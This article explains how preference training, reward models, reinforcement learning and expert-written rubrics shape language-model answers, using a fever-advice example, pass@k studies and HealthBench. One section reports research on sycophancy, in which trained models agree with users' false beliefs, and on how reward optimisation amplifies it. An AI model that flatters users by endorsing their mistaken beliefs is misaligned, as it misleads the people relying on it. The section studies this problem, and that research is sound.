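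But the fitted weights don't show that γ is near 6 in a real training run. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the exponent in the formula applies to the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would then be only 1.03, and the odds would barely move. The fit also used the scale of the human ratings, while γ in a training run depends on that run's reward scale and β.

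It is also unclear how much of the effect is bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so raters could prefer some typical text because it is better written. The study gives decent evidence that human raters favour typical answers, but much less evidence about how strongly this preference affects a finished model.

### What the reward model inherits

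The base model can also affect the result through the reward model. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons, and the reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. They compared the scores of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups, one about individual achievement ("success", "freedom") and the other about relationships ("love", "family").

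Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. Earlier work had found that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to variations of "Love" (Gemma) and "Freedom" (Llama). The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same difference before any preference training.

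To check that the base model was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. With more data, around 100,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma was much smaller, but reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both. A pair of reward models from other developers kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve features of the original model.

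The study used one-word answers to sweeping questions, which are very different from medical advice, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on these reward models to see how its replies changed. The finding still matters because the formula treats the reward as a summary of the votes. Two developers could collect identical votes on the fever question, build on different base models and end up with different reward gaps. At a low β, a difference of a few hundredths between those gaps is enough to change the answer a model usually gives.

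### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the person asking. Suppose a user wrongly says that antibiotics will cure their flu. One reply agrees, and another points out that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The tendency to give the first kind of reply is called sycophancy, and researchers have often found that it grows during preference training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when the optimum should increase sycophancy. They split the replies the base model would produce into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have the higher average of e^(reward/β). The shift is largest when the base model often gives both kinds of reply. If it almost always corrects the user, there are few agreeing replies to amplify.

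When β is large, this condition depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. When β is small, a few very high scores can determine the result. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing replies score −0.1 and the tenth scores 0.5 because it is especially warm. Agreeing replies have the lower average, and with β at 1, training makes them slightly rarer. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 15.

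In this theory, a reward for agreement comes from the votes, but a simple majority isn't enough to produce one. The log-odds of agreement winning, averaged over pairs in which one reply agrees and the other corrects, must be positive. A few lopsided votes for correction can therefore outweigh many narrow votes for agreement. If agreement wins 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but loses 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction overall.

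Shapira and colleagues then tested actual reward models. They used factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, a model wrote 64 replies under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Public reward models favoured correction on most questions, but on roughly 30–40% they gave the agreeing replies the higher average score. This percentage is a rough guide, because replies written under such instructions may differ from what a model would say without them.

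They also tested whether this average predicted the effect of selecting replies by reward. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart, though that comparison alone can't show that the reward caused the difference.

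Shapira and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the reply that shares it. This would matter for chatbots that learn from their own users' ratings, as in the GPT-4o episode of 2025. They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This change is a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and they haven't tried it in training.

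Agreement with the user can presumably also affect which acceptable answer wins. If a user mentions hating doctors' waiting rooms, raters have a reason to prefer A over B, and under the formula even a slight preference is enough to favor A.

### How close real training comes

All of these results describe an optimum, which real training may not reach because a language model has a limited number of weights, a training run has a limited budget, and the reward model is only an estimate. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the chosen one. The theory above concerns only which distribution is the target.

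Zhang and Ranganath measured how far training can miss its optimum. They started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and two public preference datasets. A judge model relabelled all the comparisons, so they knew the true preferences exactly. They trained with several methods and measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. RLHF fell well short of the win rate that its optimum implies. Lowering β should have raised the win rate steadily, but on one dataset the win rate was 55% at β = 1, 69% at 0.1, 64% at 0.01 and 70% at 0.001.

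A noisy reward model wasn't the main reason for the shortfall. The learned reward models agreed with the judge on 81–83% of pairs, and replacing them with the judge mostly made results worse, with win rates between 42% and 55%. How well a run minimised its training loss predicted its win rate much better than β did. DPO also fell short when β was low, while SFT performed about as predicted.

So the 98% for B describes what the objective rewards, and a given model may end up well short of it. This result comes from one small model trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm, and developers with more computing power and better-tuned methods may get closer. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it changes no weights. If B always scores above A, best-of-4 returns A only when all four samples are A. When the model's initial odds are 4 to 3 in favor of A, best-of-4 returns B 89%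 of the time, whether raters preferred B by 60 to 40 or by 51 to 49.

Noise in the votes doesn't make the optimum less concentrated either. Suppose the public is evenly split between A and B, and a developer collects 100 votes. About a third of the time, chance alone will produce a split of 55 to 45 or wider. With β at 0.1, the model would choose B 85% of the time if B got 55 votes, and 9% of the time if B got 45. Distinguishing a true 51% from an even split would take nearly 10,000 votes on that pair, and most pairs get only a handful.

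Rater error is also the best argument for letting the majority win. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this is probably random error. If raters sometimes click the wrong button or misread an answer, amplifying the majority removes their mistakes. In their experiments, moderate settings worked better than reproducing the vote shares exactly. The argument holds if the 40 people who chose A had misread the question, but if they were picturing a healthy adult, amplification removes an answer that suits many of the people who ask.

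## Whether training adds answers or chooses among existing ones

A base model already gives all four fever answers, so training on that question can only choose among them. Researchers disagree about harder problems, such as a competition question that the base model nearly always gets wrong and the trained model usually gets right. Some argue that reinforcement learning only sharpens the model, concentrating probability on solutions the base model would already have produced in a feasible number of tries. Others argue that it creates new abilities, so the trained model solves problems the base model would not solve in any feasible number of tries.

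A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking no answer is ever new to it. Both the claim that training adds answers and the claim that it chooses among existing ones therefore have to specify the number of tries.

### Counting tries

Two measures test the claims. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single try. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If one try at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

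pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 5% of the time. After training, the model always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%, but pass@64 has fallen from 96% to 50%. The base model pulls ahead from the 14th try. If training only sharpens, the base model should catch up in this way as k grows. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead.

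The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). On mathematics and programming problems, the base models caught up with their trained versions when both were given many attempts per problem (large k). The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often shrank as training continued. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could add new ways of reasoning.

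Later runs have shown the same crossing, though sometimes on thin evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do. The pass@64 scores would fit 20 and then 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop would be a single problem.

### Selecting a method and improving it

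Pass@k curves don't show what changed in the model's reasoning. To study this, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) used a task in which they controlled the methods the model had learned. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. They renamed the eleven numbers in every problem (7 might become "e10") so that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct couldn't use the arithmetic it already knew.

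Half the problems gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result, while the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which is easy when the start is known. When it isn't, the model has to carry an unknown x through every step and solve an equation. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from the end, which is easier when the start is unknown. Either method can in principle solve either kind.

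The researchers fine-tuned three versions on worked solutions with two to five steps. One was trained only on forward reasoning, one only on backward reasoning, and one on both, with the method picked at random for each problem. All three then solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers next used GRPO to train them on problems with six to nine steps, rewarding only the correct final answer. The version trained on both methods reached at least 95% in all three runs, while the forward-only version levelled off near 60% and the backward-only version near 50%.

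The table shows accuracy on the long problems, including a comparison in which reinforcement learning used only short ones.

| Methods taught | Asked for | After SFT | After RL on short problems | After RL on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Start | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
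| Both | Result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Start | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

A model can learn which method suits which problem (selection) or learn to carry out a method with fewer mistakes (improvement). The backward-only version had no methods to choose between, so its rise from 38.9% to 96.0% came from improvement. Training on short problems alone raised the score of the version taught both methods by 27 points on problems with known starts, because it learned to use forward reasoning on them and could already carry it out. It gained only 5 points on problems with unknown starts, probably because it still made mistakes when undoing six or more steps. Improvement required longer problems in training and was slower than selection, which took only about 40 training steps.

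The forward-only version never developed backward reasoning. The model also learned to chain several problems together through reinforcement learning only if the SFT examples had included short chains. These results support the sharpening claim about methods, but the model went from 39% to 96% on problems longer than any in its demonstrations, so it became much more capable in practice.

The experiment used one small model and at most 1,000 training steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training would produce new methods. Training also didn't always select successfully between existing methods. With a learning rate five times as high, the version taught both methods ended at 54%, about the same as the single-method versions.

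### Agents that solve fewer tasks

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the coverage of 14 base models and their released post-trained versions on three benchmarks of agent tasks, where a model uses tools over several turns. Ordinary text contains few examples of this, so post-training might be expected to add more here than in mathematics. The models came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

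On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of gemma-4-31B, the largest Gemma model, solved 88% of tasks at least once in 128 tries, against 56% for the post-trained version. The post-trained version was more consistent, solving 26% of tasks on every try, while the base version solved none on every try. After about three tries, the base version had solved more tasks at least once than the post-trained version. The 4B base model still hadn't caught up with its post-trained version after 128 tries.

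The sharpening tax reduces each pair of curves to one number. For each model, Oh and colleagues average the gap between pass@128 and pass@k over all smaller k, then divide by the failure rate on the first try. The tax is the base model's figure minus the post-trained model's. It was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax means that the post-trained model gains less from retrying. This can happen even if it solves more tasks overall, because a model that solves everything it can by its second try has little to gain from the other 126. The base model therefore didn't have higher coverage in every one of the 36 cases, though its curve ended higher in most of the comparisons.

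The base and post-trained models also ran under different conditions. The base models used a harness, a simple prompt with lenient rules for reading their tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models did worse with this harness, so they used each benchmark's standard setup. The researchers also switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning, which may have reduced their successes. Because developers don't fully disclose how they trained these models, the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT or DPO.

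A smaller experiment in the same study isolates reinforcement learning better. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the standard algorithm PPO raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature on puzzles the model kept failing and lowered it on easy ones, pass@1 after training was 61.1% and pass@128 was 69.7%. Some of the lost coverage was therefore avoidable, but the model still covered less than before training.

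### Evidence that training does more

"Sharpening" can also mean, more literally, making a model's most likely texts even more likely, whether or not they are right. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by changing only the reward. Some runs rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, while others used the probability that the original model gave to the text as the reward.

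Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the reward was correctness. When the reward was the model's own probability, it scored 63.5% at its best checkpoint and 19.6% by the end of training. Every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so this reward favours ever shorter answers. Rewarding correctness also raised pass@k for a 4B model on harder competition problems.

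This is good evidence that greater confidence alone doesn't explain what reinforcement learning achieves. But Yue and colleagues make a different claim, about training in which a check determines which of the model's existing answers the algorithm favours. The higher pass@k is more direct evidence against their claim, although the starting model had already been through post-training.

Clay and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning seems limited to existing answers because the reward usually comes only at the end of an attempt. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. A complete solution then appears once in 100,000 tries, too rarely for a check on the final answer to reinforce it. A reward for partial progress can reinforce the first step after about ten tries, and then the next.

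They tried this on one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of samples before training and 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer. When a model judge also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, accuracy reached 92.2%. Some solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

The result shows how much the reward matters, but not that training gave the model an ability beyond the base model's coverage. A rate of 3.9% means five correct answers in 128 samples, so the original model would have passed a pass@128 test on this problem. The researchers also trained a version to avoid the right answer, which brought its success rate to zero. Partial credit improved that version's intermediate steps, but it still never reached the answer. A simpler test rewarded models for reproducing an exact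 film quotation. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero.

Researchers can study this more closely in chess, where each position has few legal moves and they can estimate the probability of every one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward only if every move was correct.

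On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. These opposing effects help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. Lowering the temperature would not have had the same effect. In a model with 50 million parameters, the best single temperature-like adjustment accounted for only 17% of the difference between the move probabilities before and after training.

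The model may already have been able to produce the promoted moves before training. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 tries 48% of the time.

### The starting point matters

Studies may disagree partly because their models had different abilities before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model can already produce some complete solutions. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that used both.

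After learning the operations separately, Qwen3-1.7B carried out each one perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each. It still solved none after reinforcement learning. When the model was first trained on 100 worked examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 6% to 45% and pass@64 from 18% to 48%. With 300 examples, pass@1 rose from 75% to 99% and pass@64 from 89% to 100%. Reinforcement learning therefore raised coverage (pass@64) considerably when successes were rare but present, while most of the gain was in reliability (pass@1) when they were already common.

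Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, also found that coverage can grow. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qu notes that in the same study, the usual order of SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to sharpen the model's output distribution.

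### Several right answers, one survivor

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct, however many other correct answers exist. If fever advice is tested only on the paracetamol limit, a model that gives all four answers and a model that gives only A both score 100% at any k. Training can therefore discard acceptable answers without lowering pass@k.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives an equation for the drift that Lochab and colleagues observed, for the case where training simply maximises the average reward. For two answers i and j,

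rate of change of ln(P(i) / P(j)) = P(i) × a(i) − P(j) × a(j)

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average. Two passing answers have the same a, so the likelier one pulls ahead as long as a is positive. The paper calls collapse inevitable, but by its own equation the drift stops once every answer passes, because a is then zero.

In one demonstration, a grid had two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Attempts reached both endpoints early in GRPO training, but by the end nearly all went to the one with 35 paths. On HypoSpace, a benchmark that lists every valid answer to each problem, language models trained with GRPO recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid three-dimensional structures and 10% of the valid logical programs.

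Dividing each reward by the answer's frequency in its group raised those figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. In a group of ten, an answer that appears five times earns a reward of 2 each time, while one that appears once earns 10, so both earn the same total. The correction needs a program that can recognise when two answers are the same, which is simple for graphs but much harder for medical advice in free text.

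### Guesses, rare successes and new proofs

Lucky guesses can make a base model's coverage look better than it is. Random guessing on a question with four options gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing helps less there, though 128 random guesses would still include the right answer 12% of the time. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful solutions, as Yue and colleagues did. Oh and colleagues chose agent benchmarks partly because these check intermediate actions as well as the outcome. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the WebShop gap, although it may explain part of the crossing in mathematics.

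Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't produce an answer. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 2%. In Qu's experiment, Gemma-3-1B solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning and about 48% afterwards, which looks like a new ability. But according to the training logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. The same caution applies to trained models, since gemma-4-31B might solve some of the WebShop tasks it "never" solved with a few hundred more attempts. The sharpening claim can't be refuted without a limit on tries, because its defenders can always ask for more samples.

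Even if training only chooses among familiar steps, the result can be new to everyone. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes it about once in seven tries, so a proof that was out of reach in practice becomes achievable even though each step was already likely.

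AI systems have proved results that had been open problems. Oh and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 report on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. Such proofs refute the idea that a model can't produce anything new if it only recombines what it learned in pretraining. They don't settle whether reinforcement learning made the proofs possible, since testing that would require sampling the base models, perhaps billions of times. Oh and colleagues suggest that an open problem may be solved by an unusual attempt that works only once. If so, a developer who hopes for such results has a reason to preserve coverage, because training for reliability can make unusual attempts rarer.

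## Domain-specific reinforcement learning with expert rubrics

In medicine, law and finance, automatic checks measure little of what makes an answer good. A contract can contain every required clause and still serve the client badly. Comparing each answer with one expert's reply is also unreliable, because a different reply may be just as good. For this reason, *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese online consultations, uses no reference answers.

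Developers use rubrics instead. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write the criteria, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about these professionals.

### From criteria to a reward

Experts or a model write the criteria for each prompt and give each one a weight. After a judge model has marked the sampled answers, the usual reward for each is a weighted sum:

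reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out.

Suppose physicians write three criteria for the fever question, and the judge counts "see a doctor if it lasts" in answer A as naming warning signs.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
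|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks about age and other illness | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Is short | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

C wins by one point. If the physicians cut the second weight from 6 to 4, A wins 8 to 7, though neither answer has changed.

GRPO amplifies this small difference. In a group of five As and five Cs, dividing by the standard deviation gives each higher-scoring reply +1 and each lower-scoring reply −1 whatever the gap between them, so a one-point lead affects training as much as a six-point lead. A long reply that asks about age and also names warning signs would beat both A and C under either set of weights, scoring 11 or 9 points. If the model ever samples such a reply, training will favour it.

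Physicians sometimes edit criteria drafted by a model instead of writing them from scratch. For *MedRealMM*, a model drafted the criteria from the original doctor's reply, with weights between −20 and 20, and physicians removed or revised any that were too specific to that reply. Length became a criterion because the consultation platform, JD Health, limits the length of each message, so the preference for short replies reflects a company rule as well as medical judgement.

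*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes the instructions for a model that writes criteria. The model must write three to six yes-or-no criteria, including a check for dangerous recommendations when safety is at stake. Where a medical claim is debatable, the criterion must be about the reasoning rather than the conclusion. Under that rule, A and B could both pass on the fever question if each explained its advice.

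Developers can also combine the marks by priority instead of using a weighted sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give essential criteria priority over additional ones when training models on questions about images. If asking about age were essential and had strict priority, C would beat A whatever the other weights were. Their system also checks criteria with ordinary code where possible and leaves the rest to a judge model. Developers can similarly mix whole tasks, using verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which the two kinds of reward worked better together than either did alone.

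### How well rubric training works

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. They presented the results in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones, both from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

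The researchers compared two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. The first was the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the second, the judge read all the criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better overall, but nobody can tell from it how the judge weighed the criteria, such as how much it took off for failing to ask about age.

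Compared with training on direct ratings from a judge given no rubric, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations graded on physicians' criteria. It scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain on a score of 20% would be about six points. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria.

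Direct rating is a weak baseline, though, because its judge had no reference answer either. The researchers separated the two kinds of help in a smaller experiment, where they trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
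| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone improved on direct rating by about eight points, as did a rubric written without one. Using both improved on it by twelve. The physicians' criteria did no better than those written by a model that had first been given a good answer.

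Rubric criteria written from a single reference answer can penalize other acceptable answers. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 mEq, and the rubric gives 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending that amount. A reply that recommends a different amount loses those points, even if another physician would defend that choice.

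Weights had little effect on the average score in these tests, where removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights can still change which answer is preferred in a particular conversation, as in the fever example, because an average over a thousand conversations can stay level while the preferred answer to many of them changes.

Some of the improvement on HealthBench may be specific to that test, because it also uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence, since that test is multiple-choice and has fixed answers.

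Human experts played a larger part in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, another company that sells training data. Its prompts are dense practical tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each. One expert drafted each prompt and a reference response, an expert wrote criteria against that response, a second expert reviewed them, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

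Before writing any criteria, the experts restated what the user wanted. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Criteria based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. The experts also tested each criterion by editing a response to reverse the correct verdict, then checking that the judge's verdict reversed too. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed at first because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration.

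Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. All criteria counted equally, so fever answers A and C would tie with two out of three. The share of criteria the model met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% of a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger without this training. Scores also rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of instruction following.

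That is a large gain from little data, but it comes from a single training run. The study also had no matching run with model-written criteria, so it doesn't show that expert authorship caused the gain. Mehta and colleagues cite separate work in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones, but Gunjal and colleagues found no advantage for human-written rubrics in training.

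### The physicians' criteria in HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. People and models produced the conversations, which cover patients' and clinicians' questions in 49 languages. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for doing harm. A model grades each answer against its criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

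OpenAI also had physicians mark a sample of answers against 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians marked the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because 77% of all the marks were passes. Two physicians who each passed 77% of answers at random would disagree about 35% of the time. By that rough calculation, Cohen's kappa is about 0.36, close to the 0.39 for ordinary annotators on HelpSteer2. Expertise and written criteria don't seem to have made these judges agree much more than ordinary raters do, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

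OpenAI reports that agreement between physicians was 55% to 75%, and that agreement between physicians and the model grader was in the same range. A grader can't match two physicians who contradict each other, so disagreement between physicians limits how well any grader can appear to do.

Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they mark, explain only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance, and the data can't separate the two because no physician marked the same case twice.

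Missing information has a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of cases where the prompt was clear but medicine itself was uncertain. Stating the patient's age might therefore do more to help physicians agree on the fever question than a longer rubric would. But this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

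HealthBench's physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking context (30.0% of cases), followed by criteria about emergency referrals (25.8%). The fever question involves both, because C depends on the criteria about seeking context and B on those about emergency referrals.

All these figures concern whether an answer met a criterion. They don't measure how much physicians would agree on which criteria to include, or on whether asking about age should earn 6 points or 4.

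HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It has 525 conversations based on clinicians' professional questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and its score adjusts for length because longer answers can influence automated graders. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the OpenAI paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, describes three phases of review, with at least three physicians adjudicating every example. More review should remove careless mistakes, but each conversation still has only one set of criteria, and the score doesn't show who disagreed.

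### Who supplies the judgements

Many experts work for AI developers through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao writes questions from her own experience, such as whether a child with a cough or fever should see a doctor, and then looks for replies that are misleading, unsafe or alarmist. Mercor's experts consult colleagues in their field, write a rubric and use it to grade replies. One physician could take points from B because she finds "see a doctor today" alarmist, while another could consider B the only safe reply.

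The work pays some people well. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that the AI training jobs Mercor fills pay an average of $105 an hour. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, compares Mercor's advertisements with the wider industry. PYMNTS reports rates that Bloomberg found in recruiters' advertisements.

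| Work | Hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Doctors in Mercor's network | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer, all employers | $31 | Dagens PS |

Most of these are advertised rates, which differ widely between platforms. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for work in the same broad category of law, medicine and finance.

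Advertised rates also don't show what people earn or how carefully they can work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. The platform then withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A copywriter told 凤凰网 that she joined a project where several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and that it stopped two days later and was then cancelled. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged that some contractors had used AI to critique the AI, so some "expert" judgements may come from another model.

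Mercor earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The summary lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers.

The experts often don't know which developer they are working for. CBS News found that job postings usually leave out the developer's name and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. Managers on the copywriter's project referred only to "the client". A person who gets answer C from a chatbot can't find out whether physicians wrote a criterion about asking for the patient's age, how many did, or who chose its weight.

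### What developers have said about their own training

OpenAI has published the conversations, criteria and code for HealthBench, its test of health answers. When it released ChatGPT for Clinicians together with HealthBench Professional, it announced that GPT-5.4 had beaten physicians on the new benchmark, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* says OpenAI also reported that physicians had rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate in its tests of the product.

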